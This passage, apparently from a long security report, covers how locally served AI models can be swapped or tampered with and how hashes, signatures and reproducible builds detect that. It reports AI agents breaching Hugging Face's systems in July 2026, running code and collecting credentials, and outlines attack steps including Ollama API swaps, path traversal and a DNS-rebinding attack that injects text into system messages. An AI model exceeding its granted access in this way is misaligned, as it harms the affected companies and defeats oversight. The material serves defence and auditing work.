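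The rate also differs between kinds of model. All five repositories offered "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, which are models modified to refuse fewer requests. These versions rarely come from the original publisher, and many are harmless. But downloading one from a new, unknown account is riskier than the average download, while downloading a well-known quantizer's copy of a popular model is probably less risky.

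### Did the 2026 breach reach hosted models?

Each of these attackers needed only an ordinary account. An intruder who controlled the hub could mount a more serious attack by replacing a trusted publisher's file without changing its address.

In July 2026, AI agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made a processing server run their code, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said its publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype were involved. Its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), states that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and had complete control of at least one.

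In a statement on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site. It also said it had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. The assurance about software is firmer because the company reported checking those files. For models, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering, and it didn't explain in the statement how it had looked.

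*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents gained write access to the company's private source code. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the absence of an unauthorized software release does not prove that the agents lacked write access. However, Breached.Company reports that network restrictions blocked the agents' attempts to reach the hub's main database. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to a test of hacking skills.

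The agents had enough access to make tampering a reasonable worry, but there is no sign that they altered a public model. It is unclear from these accounts whether they could have. The blocked database makes it less likely, but a hub normally keeps files of several gigabytes in separate storage, which the block may not have covered.

The agents were active from 9 to 13 July, so users who have a digest recorded before 9 July and kept outside Hugging Face can use it to check whether a model file has changed since then. The digest on the download page is weaker evidence, because an intruder who could replace a file on the hub might also be able to replace its digest.

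## How can a model be replaced on the machine that serves it?

A company can download the right copy of Qwen3.5-4B and still serve a different model, as in the earlier example of the forgotten test entry. Somebody can point the model's name at another file, change the model's template, or replace the server program. With Ollama, the first two take only a few requests to the server, which doesn't require a password.

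### From a name to a file

Ollama normally keeps its models in the folder `.ollama/models`, whose layout Murtuza mapped. One subfolder contains a manifest for each model name, a short JSON file that lists the digests of the model's parts. These parts include the weights, Ollama's chat template, any standing instructions and the default settings. They are stored in a second subfolder, `blobs`, where each file is named after its own SHA-256 digest. To load a model, the server opens the manifest for the requested name and then the files whose digests it lists.

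Two models can share a part, which saves space. Copying a model to a new name duplicates only the manifest, and deleting a name removes a part only if no other manifest refers to that part.

It also means that someone can swap the company's model by rewriting its manifest, a file of perhaps a few hundred bytes. The 2.74-gigabyte Qwen file may still be in `blobs` with the correct digest, so an auditor has to start from the name that clients use and follow the manifest to the parts it lists.

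Someone who can write to the folder directly can also alter a part without changing its name. The name contains the digest from when Ollama stored the file, so the auditor has to recompute the digest to detect such a change, and the result holds only for the moment of the check. The operator can also make the server use a different folder by setting `OLLAMA_MODELS`, and every check on the old folder will still pass.

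LM Studio sorts model files into folders by publisher and repository, and llama.cpp opens whatever path the operator gives it. Neither program names the files by digest.

### Changing a model by request

Ollama accepts commands for managing models at the same address as prompts:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `/api/pull` | downloads a model from Ollama's library or another address |
| `/api/create` | registers a model, if desired with a new template or new instructions |
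| `/api/copy` | gives an existing model another name |
| `/api/delete` | removes a model name |

Ollama requires a login to run models on its own computers, publish models or download private ones, but not to use these commands on a local server. An attacker could therefore pull a different model, delete the company's Qwen entry and copy the new model to that name. Checking the digest in `/api/tags` would reveal the swap, because Ollama computes it from the manifest.

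By default, only programs on the same machine can send these commands, because Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses to reach itself. An operator who wants to use the model from another machine can set `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0, which opens the server on all the machine's network addresses. Operators can also expose the server by accident. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own example for Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, makes the port reachable from outside. Blocking the port with the Linux firewall tool ufw doesn't help, because Docker routes traffic around it.

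### How many servers are open to strangers?

The best-known measurement is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, from January 2026. The security researchers worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and recorded 7.23 million observations of Ollama servers on 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

That total includes every host seen at least once, so it is much larger than the number online on any one day. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Scanners usually tell hosts apart by IP address, and home connections often change address, so some machines were probably counted more than once.

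Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to run code or read a file, for example. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk among open servers. But Ollama advertises tool calling when a model and its template support it, even if no tools are connected, so the share of servers whose models can use tools is probably lower.

Cornelißen reports a newer and far smaller count of 7,675 open Ollama servers, which the security company Rapid7 found on 10 November 2026. Much of the difference must come from comparing a single scan with 293 days of scans, since an earlier snapshot in Censys' *Ollama Drama* contained about 10,600. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, published by insecurestack, gives a higher figure of over 25,000 servers found through the search engine Shodan in April 2026, up from 1,139 in September 2025, but attributes part of the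 rise to better indexing.

These methods differ too much to show a trend. Censys' own figures may be a better guide. According to Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, Censys recorded a 63% increase in exposed AI-related systems of all kinds in nine months.

Some open servers are decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. Rapid7 cautioned that counts of open servers should exclude them, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and the gateway LiteLLM. The first malicious request came within five hours, and 426,832 requests followed in four weeks. About three quarters only gathered information about the server, for instance by listing models or checking versions.

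Rapid7 saw signs of access by strangers in the model lists of 4,209 real servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 of them, the list included markers such as `zzvitals-beacon`, sometimes with the server's own address in the name. On 1,817, it included models pulled from a bare internet address. Whoever controls that address can learn from the pull that the server accepts commands and can make outside connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, so nobody had cleaned up those lists for about five months.

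Another sign was that 1,190 servers each had models named gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus, presumably small models under famous names. Owners also create such names, on Ollama's advice, so this is weaker evidence of an intruder.

Rapid7 read only the model lists and sent no prompts. The results show that strangers could add models to thousands of servers, but not how often they replaced one the owner was using. A stranger who deletes llama3.2 and copies another model to that name leaves nothing unusual in the list of names, and an outside scanner doesn't know which digest the owner expects.

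### When a digest became a file path

Ollama versions before 0.1.34 had a flaw in how they located model files, known as CVE-2024-37032 or Probllama. To find one of a model's parts, the server adds the digest from the manifest to the path of the `blobs` folder. The digest should consist of "sha256" and 64 hexadecimal digits, but the security company Mondoo explains that these versions didn't check this.

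The manifest comes from the site that supplies the model, and an attacker can run such a site. The attacker would ask the server to pull a model from there and put a path in the digest field. In a path, `../` means "go up one folder", so the server might combine the two pieces like this:

`/root/.ollama/models/blobs/` + `../../../../etc/passwd` = `/etc/passwd`

The server would then treat a system file as part of a model. An attacker could use this to overwrite files outside the model folder and, in some setups, run code. The fix was to reject any digest in the wrong format.

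People still seem to be trying the old attack. In its November scan, Rapid7 found encoded paths in the model names on 55 servers. Some were paths to password files, and on ten servers some led to the private key that identifies the server to Ollama. Rapid7 could not tell which versions these servers ran or whether anyone had obtained a file.

### A web page that rewrites the template

A server that strangers cannot connect to can still be at risk, because its owner's web browser can connect to it. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes an attack that Oasis Security demonstrated in August. NemoClaw is NVIDIA's software for running AI agents inside a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. It can use Ollama as its model server, which the affected versions started on the address 0.0.0.0.

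The attack has four steps:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's website, which uses port 11434, the same as Ollama.
2. The attacker changes the address registered for the website's name to 127.0.0.1, the user's own machine.
3. The page sends a request to its own website. The browser goes by the name and allows it, but the request now reaches the user's Ollama server.
4. The request uses `/api/create` to give the model an altered chat template.

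The technique in steps 2 and 3 is called DNS rebinding. Ollama has defended against it since version 0.1.29, released in March 2024. It reads the website name that the browser includes in each request and rejects the request if it doesn't recognize the name. But Ollama skips this check when it listens on any address other than the machine's own, so NemoClaw's setting disabled the check.

The altered template left the weights unchanged but added the attacker's text to every system message, the part of a conversation that sets the model's standing instructions. The text kept appearing in later conversations, even when the agent supplied its own system message. The sandbox offered no protection because the agent ran inside it, while the altered model server ran outside.

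Oasis tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox. Nobody had reported a real-world case by 25 August. NemoClaw 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux but only displayed a warning on Windows. On 27 August, eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported a patch for the flaw, which was by then listed as CVE-2026-65105.

### Flaws in the server programs

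An outsider who can run code on the machine doesn't need the model-management commands. The main flaws of 2025 and 2026 include these:

| Flaw | Program | What an outsider could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM with the Mooncake add-on | run code by sending a malicious pickle | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-62164 | vLLM | crash the server and possibly run code, using malformed prompt data | 0.11.1 |
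| CVE-2026-7482 | Ollama | read parts of the server's memory | 0.17.1 |
| CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249 | Ollama for Windows | install a program through the updater | no fix by 10 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp's RPC server | run code | build b12658 |

The Ollama memory flaw changes no files. However, an attacker can use it to obtain data such as access keys and other users' conversations with only three requests, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). A stolen key may then give the attacker access to the machine itself. Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, more than two months before the flaw became public.

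The llama.cpp flaw affects only an optional component that spreads a model across several machines. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the component skips a safety check when a request tells it to copy data into a tensor with no elements. The copy can overwrite memory that the request should not reach. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives b11450 as the first affected build, and the attacker doesn't need to log in. Code running inside this component could change the weights in memory without touching the model file.

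### The server program is part of the model's answer

Even when the server loads the right weights, its answers depend on what else the program does. It can insert instructions into the prompt or forward the request to another computer. It can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model. In the most common kind, LoRA, the server replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter adds 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of that number. An adapter this small can change how the model behaves, and the digest of the original weight file stays the same.

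Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM all support adapters, so an operator can use one to change a model's behavior without altering the server program. An altered program could apply an adapter without showing it in its settings. Anyone who wants to know what produced an answer therefore has to check the server program as well as the weights.

An altered program can reach the machine through an update. Ollama's desktop version for macOS checks the signature of each update before installing it. The Windows version also had a function for this, but it approved every file, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. Tenable's *CVE-2026-42248* lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as tested and vulnerable.

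A second flaw was that the update service's response determined where the file was saved on disk. An attacker could save it in the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically, according to *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), an advisory from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team. Ollama installs updates silently, so the user might never notice. But the attacker first has to control what the updater receives, which is usually much harder than finding an open port.

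An operator who runs the server in a container can specify the image by its digest, which always refers to the same image, rather than by a label such as "latest", which can be reassigned to a new one. As with a model file, the digest doesn't show what went into the image. To establish that, an independent party would have to build the program from its published code and get an identical file. This is difficult because small differences in compilers and build settings change the output, and it isn't clear that anyone can do it for the official releases of Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM. An operator who doesn't want to rely on the released files can compile llama.cpp from source, but still has to trust the source code and the compiler.

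### Traces of which model ran

If a company suspects a swap, it can look for evidence on the machine. Murtuza ran ten prompts through Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on Windows and Linux, shut each machine down and searched its disk. The programs left very different amounts of information on disk.

LM Studio kept the most data. Murtuza recovered every prompt and answer from it, along with the time and the name of the model. LM Studio also keeps monthly logs of requests from other software, which record when it loaded each model and the addresses of clients on other machines.

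Ollama's command-line history contained the prompts that a user typed there, but not the answers or prompts from other software. The server log is more useful for identifying the model, because it can show when the server started, when it loaded a model and which requests arrived. An investigator can combine these times with the manifests and the files in `blobs`, provided nobody has deleted them.

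llama.cpp left the least. The command that starts it includes the path to the model file, and the system's command history usually records that command. The path doesn't prove what the file contained at the time. When Murtuza typed prompts into llama.cpp's interactive mode, none of them remained in the command history, so an investigator would have had to copy the computer's memory while the program was still running.

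A stranger who can only send requests to Ollama can delete a model after using it, but none of the model-management commands erases the server log. Someone who controls the machine can delete or rewrite the log too. A company can guard against this by copying each entry to another machine as the server writes it, though an operator who has altered the server program can make it write false entries from the start.

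## What do hashes and signatures prove about a model file?

After tracing a model's name to a file on the server's disk, an auditor needs either a digest from a trusted source or a signature from an expected signer to verify that it is the right file. Both are quick to check, but a match is only as trustworthy as the digest or key used.

### Where the expected digest comes from

The simplest check is to hash the downloaded file and compare the result with the digest on the download page. The `hf cache verify` command, described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, automates this by comparing the checksums of a model's local files with those on the hub. By default it only warns about missing or extra files, but the user can make it treat them as errors.

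Comparing a downloaded file's 256-bit digest with the one listed on the hub detects accidental damage very well, because random damage has only about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of leaving the digest unchanged. The check is much weaker against an intruder on the hub, who may be able to replace both the file and its listed digest.

It is safer to take the digest from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or a record the company made when it approved the file, because an intruder would have to change that source too. Digests can also identify files known to be bad, which is how Cornelißen recognized a malicious model in Ollama's library. But a saved digest only works for a version that somebody has already examined. When Qwen releases a new model, its users have no earlier record to compare it with. A signature helps here because users can check it with a key they already trust, even if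 the file is new.

### Tags, commits and digests

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which stores its past versions as commits. By default, the download command fetches the latest commit on the `main` branch, so the same command can return different files at different times.

The user can choose a version by adding `--revision` followed by a branch name, tag or commit identifier. A tag is a label, such as v1.0, that the repository's owner attaches to a commit. The owner, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can delete a tag and recreate it on another commit. Git computes a commit's identifier from the repository's contents, so a commit with changed files has a different identifier.

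A company that wants the same model every time should therefore put the commit identifier in its installation script, which is known as pinning. The identifier specifies which version the hub should send, but the company still has to hash the files to confirm that it received that version.

KServe starts model servers on clusters of machines. When it downloads a model from a hub or an online storage service, it follows a movable reference, such as a tag, and doesn't check the downloaded files against anything, according to Kliukovkin (2026) in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed that operators write the expected digest into a service's settings and that KServe refuse to start the service if the files don't match. Looking up what a tag points to before downloading isn't enough, because someone can move the tag between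 the lookup and the download.

The check adds very little time if the program hashes the data as it arrives. In Kliukovkin's test, a 140-gigabyte download took about 2,220 seconds, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing afterwards brought the total to about 3,407 seconds, 53% more, because the machine had to read all 140 gigabytes back from disk.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

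A model is usually a folder of several files, and users need to know that the files belong together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format for signing such a folder as a unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works with any type of model file. The publisher's signing program does the following:

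1. It hashes every file in the folder, usually with SHA-256. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest that lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, together with the information needed to check them. The model files stay as they were.

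According to the documentation for the reference software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user's program checks that the signature is valid, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. The user also has to specify whose signature to accept, by supplying a public key or certificate or by naming an identity, because otherwise the check would accept a signature from anyone.

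Signing each file separately would be simpler but less safe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. For example, an attacker could put last year's chat template next to this year's weights, and every signature would still be valid. With one signed manifest covering all the files, the old template's digest would not match.

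*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that the manifest lets users verify just the files they need. Some repositories hold the same weights in several formats, and someone who runs the safetensors version doesn't have to download the pickle files to check the signature.

### A one-line change to a chat template

Suppose a publisher signs a model with three files. Somebody then adds a line to the chat template that makes the model recommend a particular shop. The digests below are made up and shortened:

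| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7d1e…a904 | 7d1e…a904 |
| `tokenizer.json` | 40b9…5cf2 | 40b9…5cf2 |
| `chat_template.jinja` | c25f…1b78 | 91a3…e06d |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, and the first two files match the manifest. The template doesn't, so the program rejects the whole model. In a similar test, Red Hat deleted the `config.json` file from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, and verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

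The attacker could try to hide the change by replacing c25f…1b78 with 91a3…e06d in the manifest. All three files would then match the manifest, but the signature check would fail because the publisher signed the old version. If the attacker signed the new manifest with a different key, the files, manifest and signature would all be consistent, and only a check of the signer's identity would reveal the change.

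The attacker can more easily delete the signature file, and a program that accepts unsigned models would then load the altered one. Kliukovkin's design for KServe would therefore keep a server from starting if the signature is missing or the verification program crashes. It also has a warning-only mode for organisations that are still introducing signatures, but Kliukovkin stresses that this mode provides no protection.

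A signature check can also pass for the wrong version of a model. If the publisher's previous release had a harmful template, an attacker could offer that release again with its original files and signature. Kliukovkin suggests requiring the expected model name and, where available, the version in the signed record, but leaves open how a user would learn that a release is out of date. For an operator who has already approved one version, pinning its digest prevents this substitution and so protects better than a signature alone.

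A GGUF file includes the template, so editing the template would change the digest of the whole file, and the mismatch wouldn't show whether someone had edited the template or the weights.

### How the user learns whose key it is

With the simplest kind of signature, the publisher gives users a bare public key. Users need a reliable way to get that key, because an attacker who can replace it with their own can make any file pass verification.

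Certificates make it easier to check whose key is whose when there are many publishers. As with https connections, the user needs to trust only the certificate authority that issues them. OpenSSF's format also accepts self-signed certificates, but publishers vouch for their own keys in these, so the user still has to check whose key it is some other way, as with a bare key.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download a model and its signature from NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue, then fetch the certificate from the catalogue's own web address. The problem of a common source can return here, because an intruder who controlled the catalogue could perhaps replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate months earlier would notice, because the intruder's signature would not verify against it.

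Publishers also have to protect the private key for as long as they use it. They can keep it in a hardware device that signs on request without releasing the key. If someone steals a key from an ordinary computer, the thief's signatures look the same as the publisher's, and the publisher may not find out for a long time.

### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore, an open-source project, tries to avoid long-lived keys altogether. Its method is called keyless signing, although it does use a key for a few minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. It works like this:

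1. The signer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training system can use an identity of its own.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest and no longer needs the private key.
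4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the program stores proof of this record with the signature.

The certificate will have expired by the time most users download the model, but the record includes the time of signing, so the user's program can check that the certificate was valid then.

The log is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It achieves this with a tree of hashes. Write H for the hash function and suppose the log has four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator computes

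left = H(H(*a*), H(*b*))

right = H(H(*c*), H(*d*))

root = H(left, right)

and signs the root. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies only H(*d*) and left. The user's program hashes *c*, combines the result with H(*d*) to get right, then combines left and right and checks that it has reached the signed root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30, or 960 bytes. If the operator later altered *c*, the root would change too, and the tree would no longer agree with roots that other people had saved.

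The proof is stored with the signature, so users can check it without contacting the log. This also matters because Sigstore replaces its logs from time to time. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, it plans to start a successor to the log it opened in 2025 and then retire the older one.

The public log can reveal misuse of an account but doesn't prevent it. Someone who takes over an employee's GitHub account can obtain a genuine certificate in the employee's name, and models signed with it will pass the check. But the signature also appears in the log, where the company can find it. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own identities. If nobody does, the log offers little protection until someone investigates an incident.

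The log does not ensure that every user gets the same model, although Google argues that it does. A publisher could sign two versions, record both in the log and send them to different users, and each version would pass verification. The two entries would be public, though, so people who compared them could discover that the publisher had signed more than one version.

### Who signs models

Sigstore's method is already common for ordinary software. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, three large sources of software packages, among its users. Model publishers have been slower to adopt it. When the first stable version of the model-signing software appeared, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observed in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs gave users no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained.

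Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC catalogue and marked them with a "Signed" badge. One of its examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published it, but not that Meta released the same files.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, but it calls the feature experimental and warns that future changes may break existing setups. IBM instructs users to accept only the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. Users need to check both the address and the login service, because a different service might let a stranger claim the same address. Cohere signs all of its Command models on Hugging Face, as it announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025).

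Google has also prototyped automatic signing at Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. This takes no effort from the uploader and would help users tell Meta's account from an imitation. But the hub both confirms the identity and makes the signature, so an intruder with enough control over the hub could produce valid signatures. The signature also wouldn't reveal a change made between training and upload. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends, then again at publication.

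These publishers seem to be exceptions. The developer page for *modelvet*, a small tool that scans Hugging Face models and looks for signatures, describes signing as "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face. The page gives no count, so this is better read as one developer's impression than as a measurement.

### Who checks the signatures

Even when a model is signed, users generally have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA and IBM tell users to install the signing software and run a command after the download. Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` compares checksums and doesn't check signatures. Ollama hashes the parts of a model after downloading them and compares the results with the manifest, but this comes from the same library as the parts.

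None of the popular local programs, including Ollama, LM Studio and vLLM, appears to verify a publisher's signature when it downloads or loads a model. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that in larger serving systems, too, signature enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". An operator can put the verification command in a script that runs before the server starts. With Ollama, the script should check the original folder before registering the model, because Ollama stores the parts under names that differ from those in the signed manifest.

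Organisations that use Kubernetes to run software on clusters can use the Model Validation Operator, which Red Hat announced in its *Release Notes* for Trusted Artifact Signer. According to Kliukovkin, the operator adds a signature check to services that an administrator has labeled for it and runs the check before the server starts. Kliukovkin has also proposed building the check into KServe, whose developers were still reviewing the idea in July.

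CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory, because someone could alter the files in between.

### Records of how a model was made

A signature can cover more than a list of files. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of statement: that a model has a certain digest, that somebody made it from certain inputs by a certain process, and that it has some property, such as a test score. In each case, a named party makes and signs the statement, and the user decides whether to believe that party.

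SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for statements about how someone made a file. A SLSA record for a 4-bit Qwen file could contain the file's digest, the identity of the service that quantized it, the settings used and the exact commit of Qwen's weights it started from. SLSA's *verifying artifacts* tells users to check that they trust the service, the signature is valid and the settings are as expected.

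The value of such a record depends on who produced it. At SLSA level 1, a record exists, which mainly helps prevent mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, and at level 3 that service is hardened against tampering. Someone quantizing a model at home could write anything in a level 1 record, but to falsify a level 3 record they would have to defeat the service's protections. OpenSSF's signing software doesn't create these records, but a separate Sigstore project aims to produce them for models built on GitHub or Google's cloud.

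CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials, which list the components of a product. Its machine learning version can list a model's datasets and the model it was derived from. If someone discovers a problem in a dataset, this can help an organisation find every model that used it. The list is still a statement by its maker, who could leave something out, and signing it would not make it complete.

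Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. Each record includes the digest of the one before it. For a quantized model, the record would contain the digests of the original weights, the new file and the quantization program, along with the rounding error in each layer. The server would sign every answer together with digests of the prompt and the weights. An auditor could start from one answer and follow the records back.

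The signatures alone don't make the whole chain trustworthy. A dishonest operator who controls the key for signing answers could run a smaller model and still write the approved weights' digest in each record. Sharif's format has a field for hardware attestation at this step, and the claim about which weights are running would depend heavily on that attestation. Similarly, a signed list of training documents can prove that a certain document is on the list, but not that the developers used nothing else.

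The four proposals also differ in formal status:

| Document or format | What it ties together | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | an output file, the service that built it, the settings and the known inputs | published industry specification, version 1.2 |
| CycloneDX bill of materials | a product and its listed components | international standard, ECMA-424 |
| CoSAI's paper | a signer's identity and a claim about a model | guidance approved by CoSAI's governing board in September 2025, not a standard |
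| Sharif's draft | training data, weights, quantized file, deployment and answers | one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard |

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, lists its intended status as "Standards Track", which is the author's request rather than the IETF's decision. That version expired on 2 October.

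### What the signer's name is worth

A signature on a bad model shows only who signed it, but CoSAI argues that this is useful in itself. If a signer makes a false claim, users can stop trusting that signer and reject its other models. An organisation can also search its servers for everything that carries the same signature. Neither is possible if nobody knows who produced the file.

This works best for signers with a reputation to lose. An attacker can create a new account for each malicious model, sign with it, and abandon it when somebody notices. The signature would be valid but would link the model to a name with no reputation. Signing is more effective against impersonation. The repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter would have failed a check for OpenAI's identity, provided that OpenAI signed the real model and users required a signature.

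Withdrawing trust after a mistake is difficult. With keyless signing, the certificate expires within minutes, but the signature on a harmful model stays valid because it was made before the expiry. To reject the model, users need a list of rejected digests or a rule against its signer. In Sharif's scheme, the owner of a compromised answer-signing key removes it from a public list, and users must then reject everything signed with it, including genuine answers from before the compromise.

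A signature doesn't prove authorship. Anyone can download a model, delete the publisher's signature file and sign the same weights under another name. An entry in a public log can show who signed first, but that helps only if the real publisher signed the model.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but its paper also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". That doesn't follow, because if a company trains a dangerous model and signs it, the signature helps to show that the company released it.

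For most people who run models locally, a more practical limitation is that the publisher's signature covers only the exact files the publisher signed, not someone else's quantized copy. CoSAI expects whoever makes the copy to sign it, but that signature wouldn't prove which weights they started from.

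## Can a quantized file be rebuilt from the weights its publisher signed?

Even if Qwen signs the full-precision weights of Qwen3.5-4B and a quantizer signs a 4-bit copy, neither signature shows that the copy was made from those weights. Liu and Tsai use the term "cheating quantizer" for someone who starts from good weights but distributes something other than an honest quantization of them.

The most direct way to catch a cheating quantizer is to repeat the quantization and compare digests. This works only if every honest run produces the same bytes, and for most GGUF files, outsiders don't know enough about the original run to repeat it exactly.

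The problem is smaller when the publisher makes the quantized copies itself. IBM does this for its Granite models, using an automated process described in IBM's *gguf*. A user who already trusts IBM's weights therefore doesn't have to trust a second party.

### How Debian checks its programs

Ordinary software has a similar gap, because people can read a program's source code but usually run a compiled version that somebody else made. By the standard definition, from Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files bit for bit. The environment includes its settings and the versions of other software that the build depends on.

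The effort to make reproducible builds routine began in Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, according to GNU's *Reproducible Builds*. Debian's test system builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of packages match for Debian 12 on ordinary PC processors. Anyone who suspects that an intruder tampered with one of these packages can recompile it and compare the two copies. If several people do so, they can agree on the correct result, and any file that differs from it deserves a closer look, according to OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*.

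Very small differences can make the comparison fail. Debian's *Bug#1113813* (2025) reports that the package for llama.cpp itself differed between builds because a manual page included the build machine's processor count. Debian recorded a fix, but Reinholdtsen (2026), in *Bug#1113813*, was still pointing to test results for the same manual page in January. Such a difference is harmless, but someone has to investigate it to find that out.

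Developers can remove details of the build environment from the output, change the build so that the environment no longer affects the output, or record the environment so that others can recreate it. Debian records it in `.buildinfo` files. For quantized models, removing these details isn't enough, because different environments can produce different weights.

### What goes into a quantized file

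Liu and Tsai write quantization as a function:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*)

*T* is the quantization process and *Q* is the finished file. The inputs are:

| Symbol | Input | For a 4-bit Qwen file |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | source weights | a full-precision GGUF file converted from Qwen's safetensors |
| θ | recipe | the storage format of each tensor |
| *C* | calibration data | the importance matrix, if the quantizer used one |
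| *M* | other metadata | the tokenizer, chat template and settings |
| *E* | environment | the llama.cpp release, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |

The publisher's signature covers the original weights but none of the quantizer's choices, so it doesn't determine which *Q* a user should accept.

The publisher signs safetensors files, but *W* is a GGUF conversion that the quantizer usually makes, so a verifier also has to repeat that conversion first. Liu and Tsai did this for only one model, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, and got exactly the file that the quantizer had published. A newer version of the conversion program produced the same weights with different metadata.

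### A census of 198 popular repositories

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to find out how many files an outsider could rebuild. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each repository, preferably a Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its header. They also searched every model card, the page that describes a model. A repository passed if an outsider could obtain the source weights and any importance matrix, and if it recorded the quantization program's version and the build environment.

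None of the 198 passed. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of them (74.7%), but this overstates availability because it counts public weights in the repository that the uploader named as the base model, which for a fine-tuned model are the parent's weights. Requiring a full-precision GGUF file in the same repository as the quantized file reduced the number to 111.

No card fully described the environment in which the model was quantized. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who include it in the standard text of all their cards. No card named the compiler or the type of processor used for quantization. Sixty cards mentioned hardware, but only for running the model.

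A score of zero makes the situation look worse than it is. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a file could not have passed on its metadata alone. A verifier can also guess the environment and run the quantization, and if the bytes match, it doesn't matter that the environment was a guess. Liu and Tsai rebuilt three of the 198 files in the census this way and did not try most of the others.

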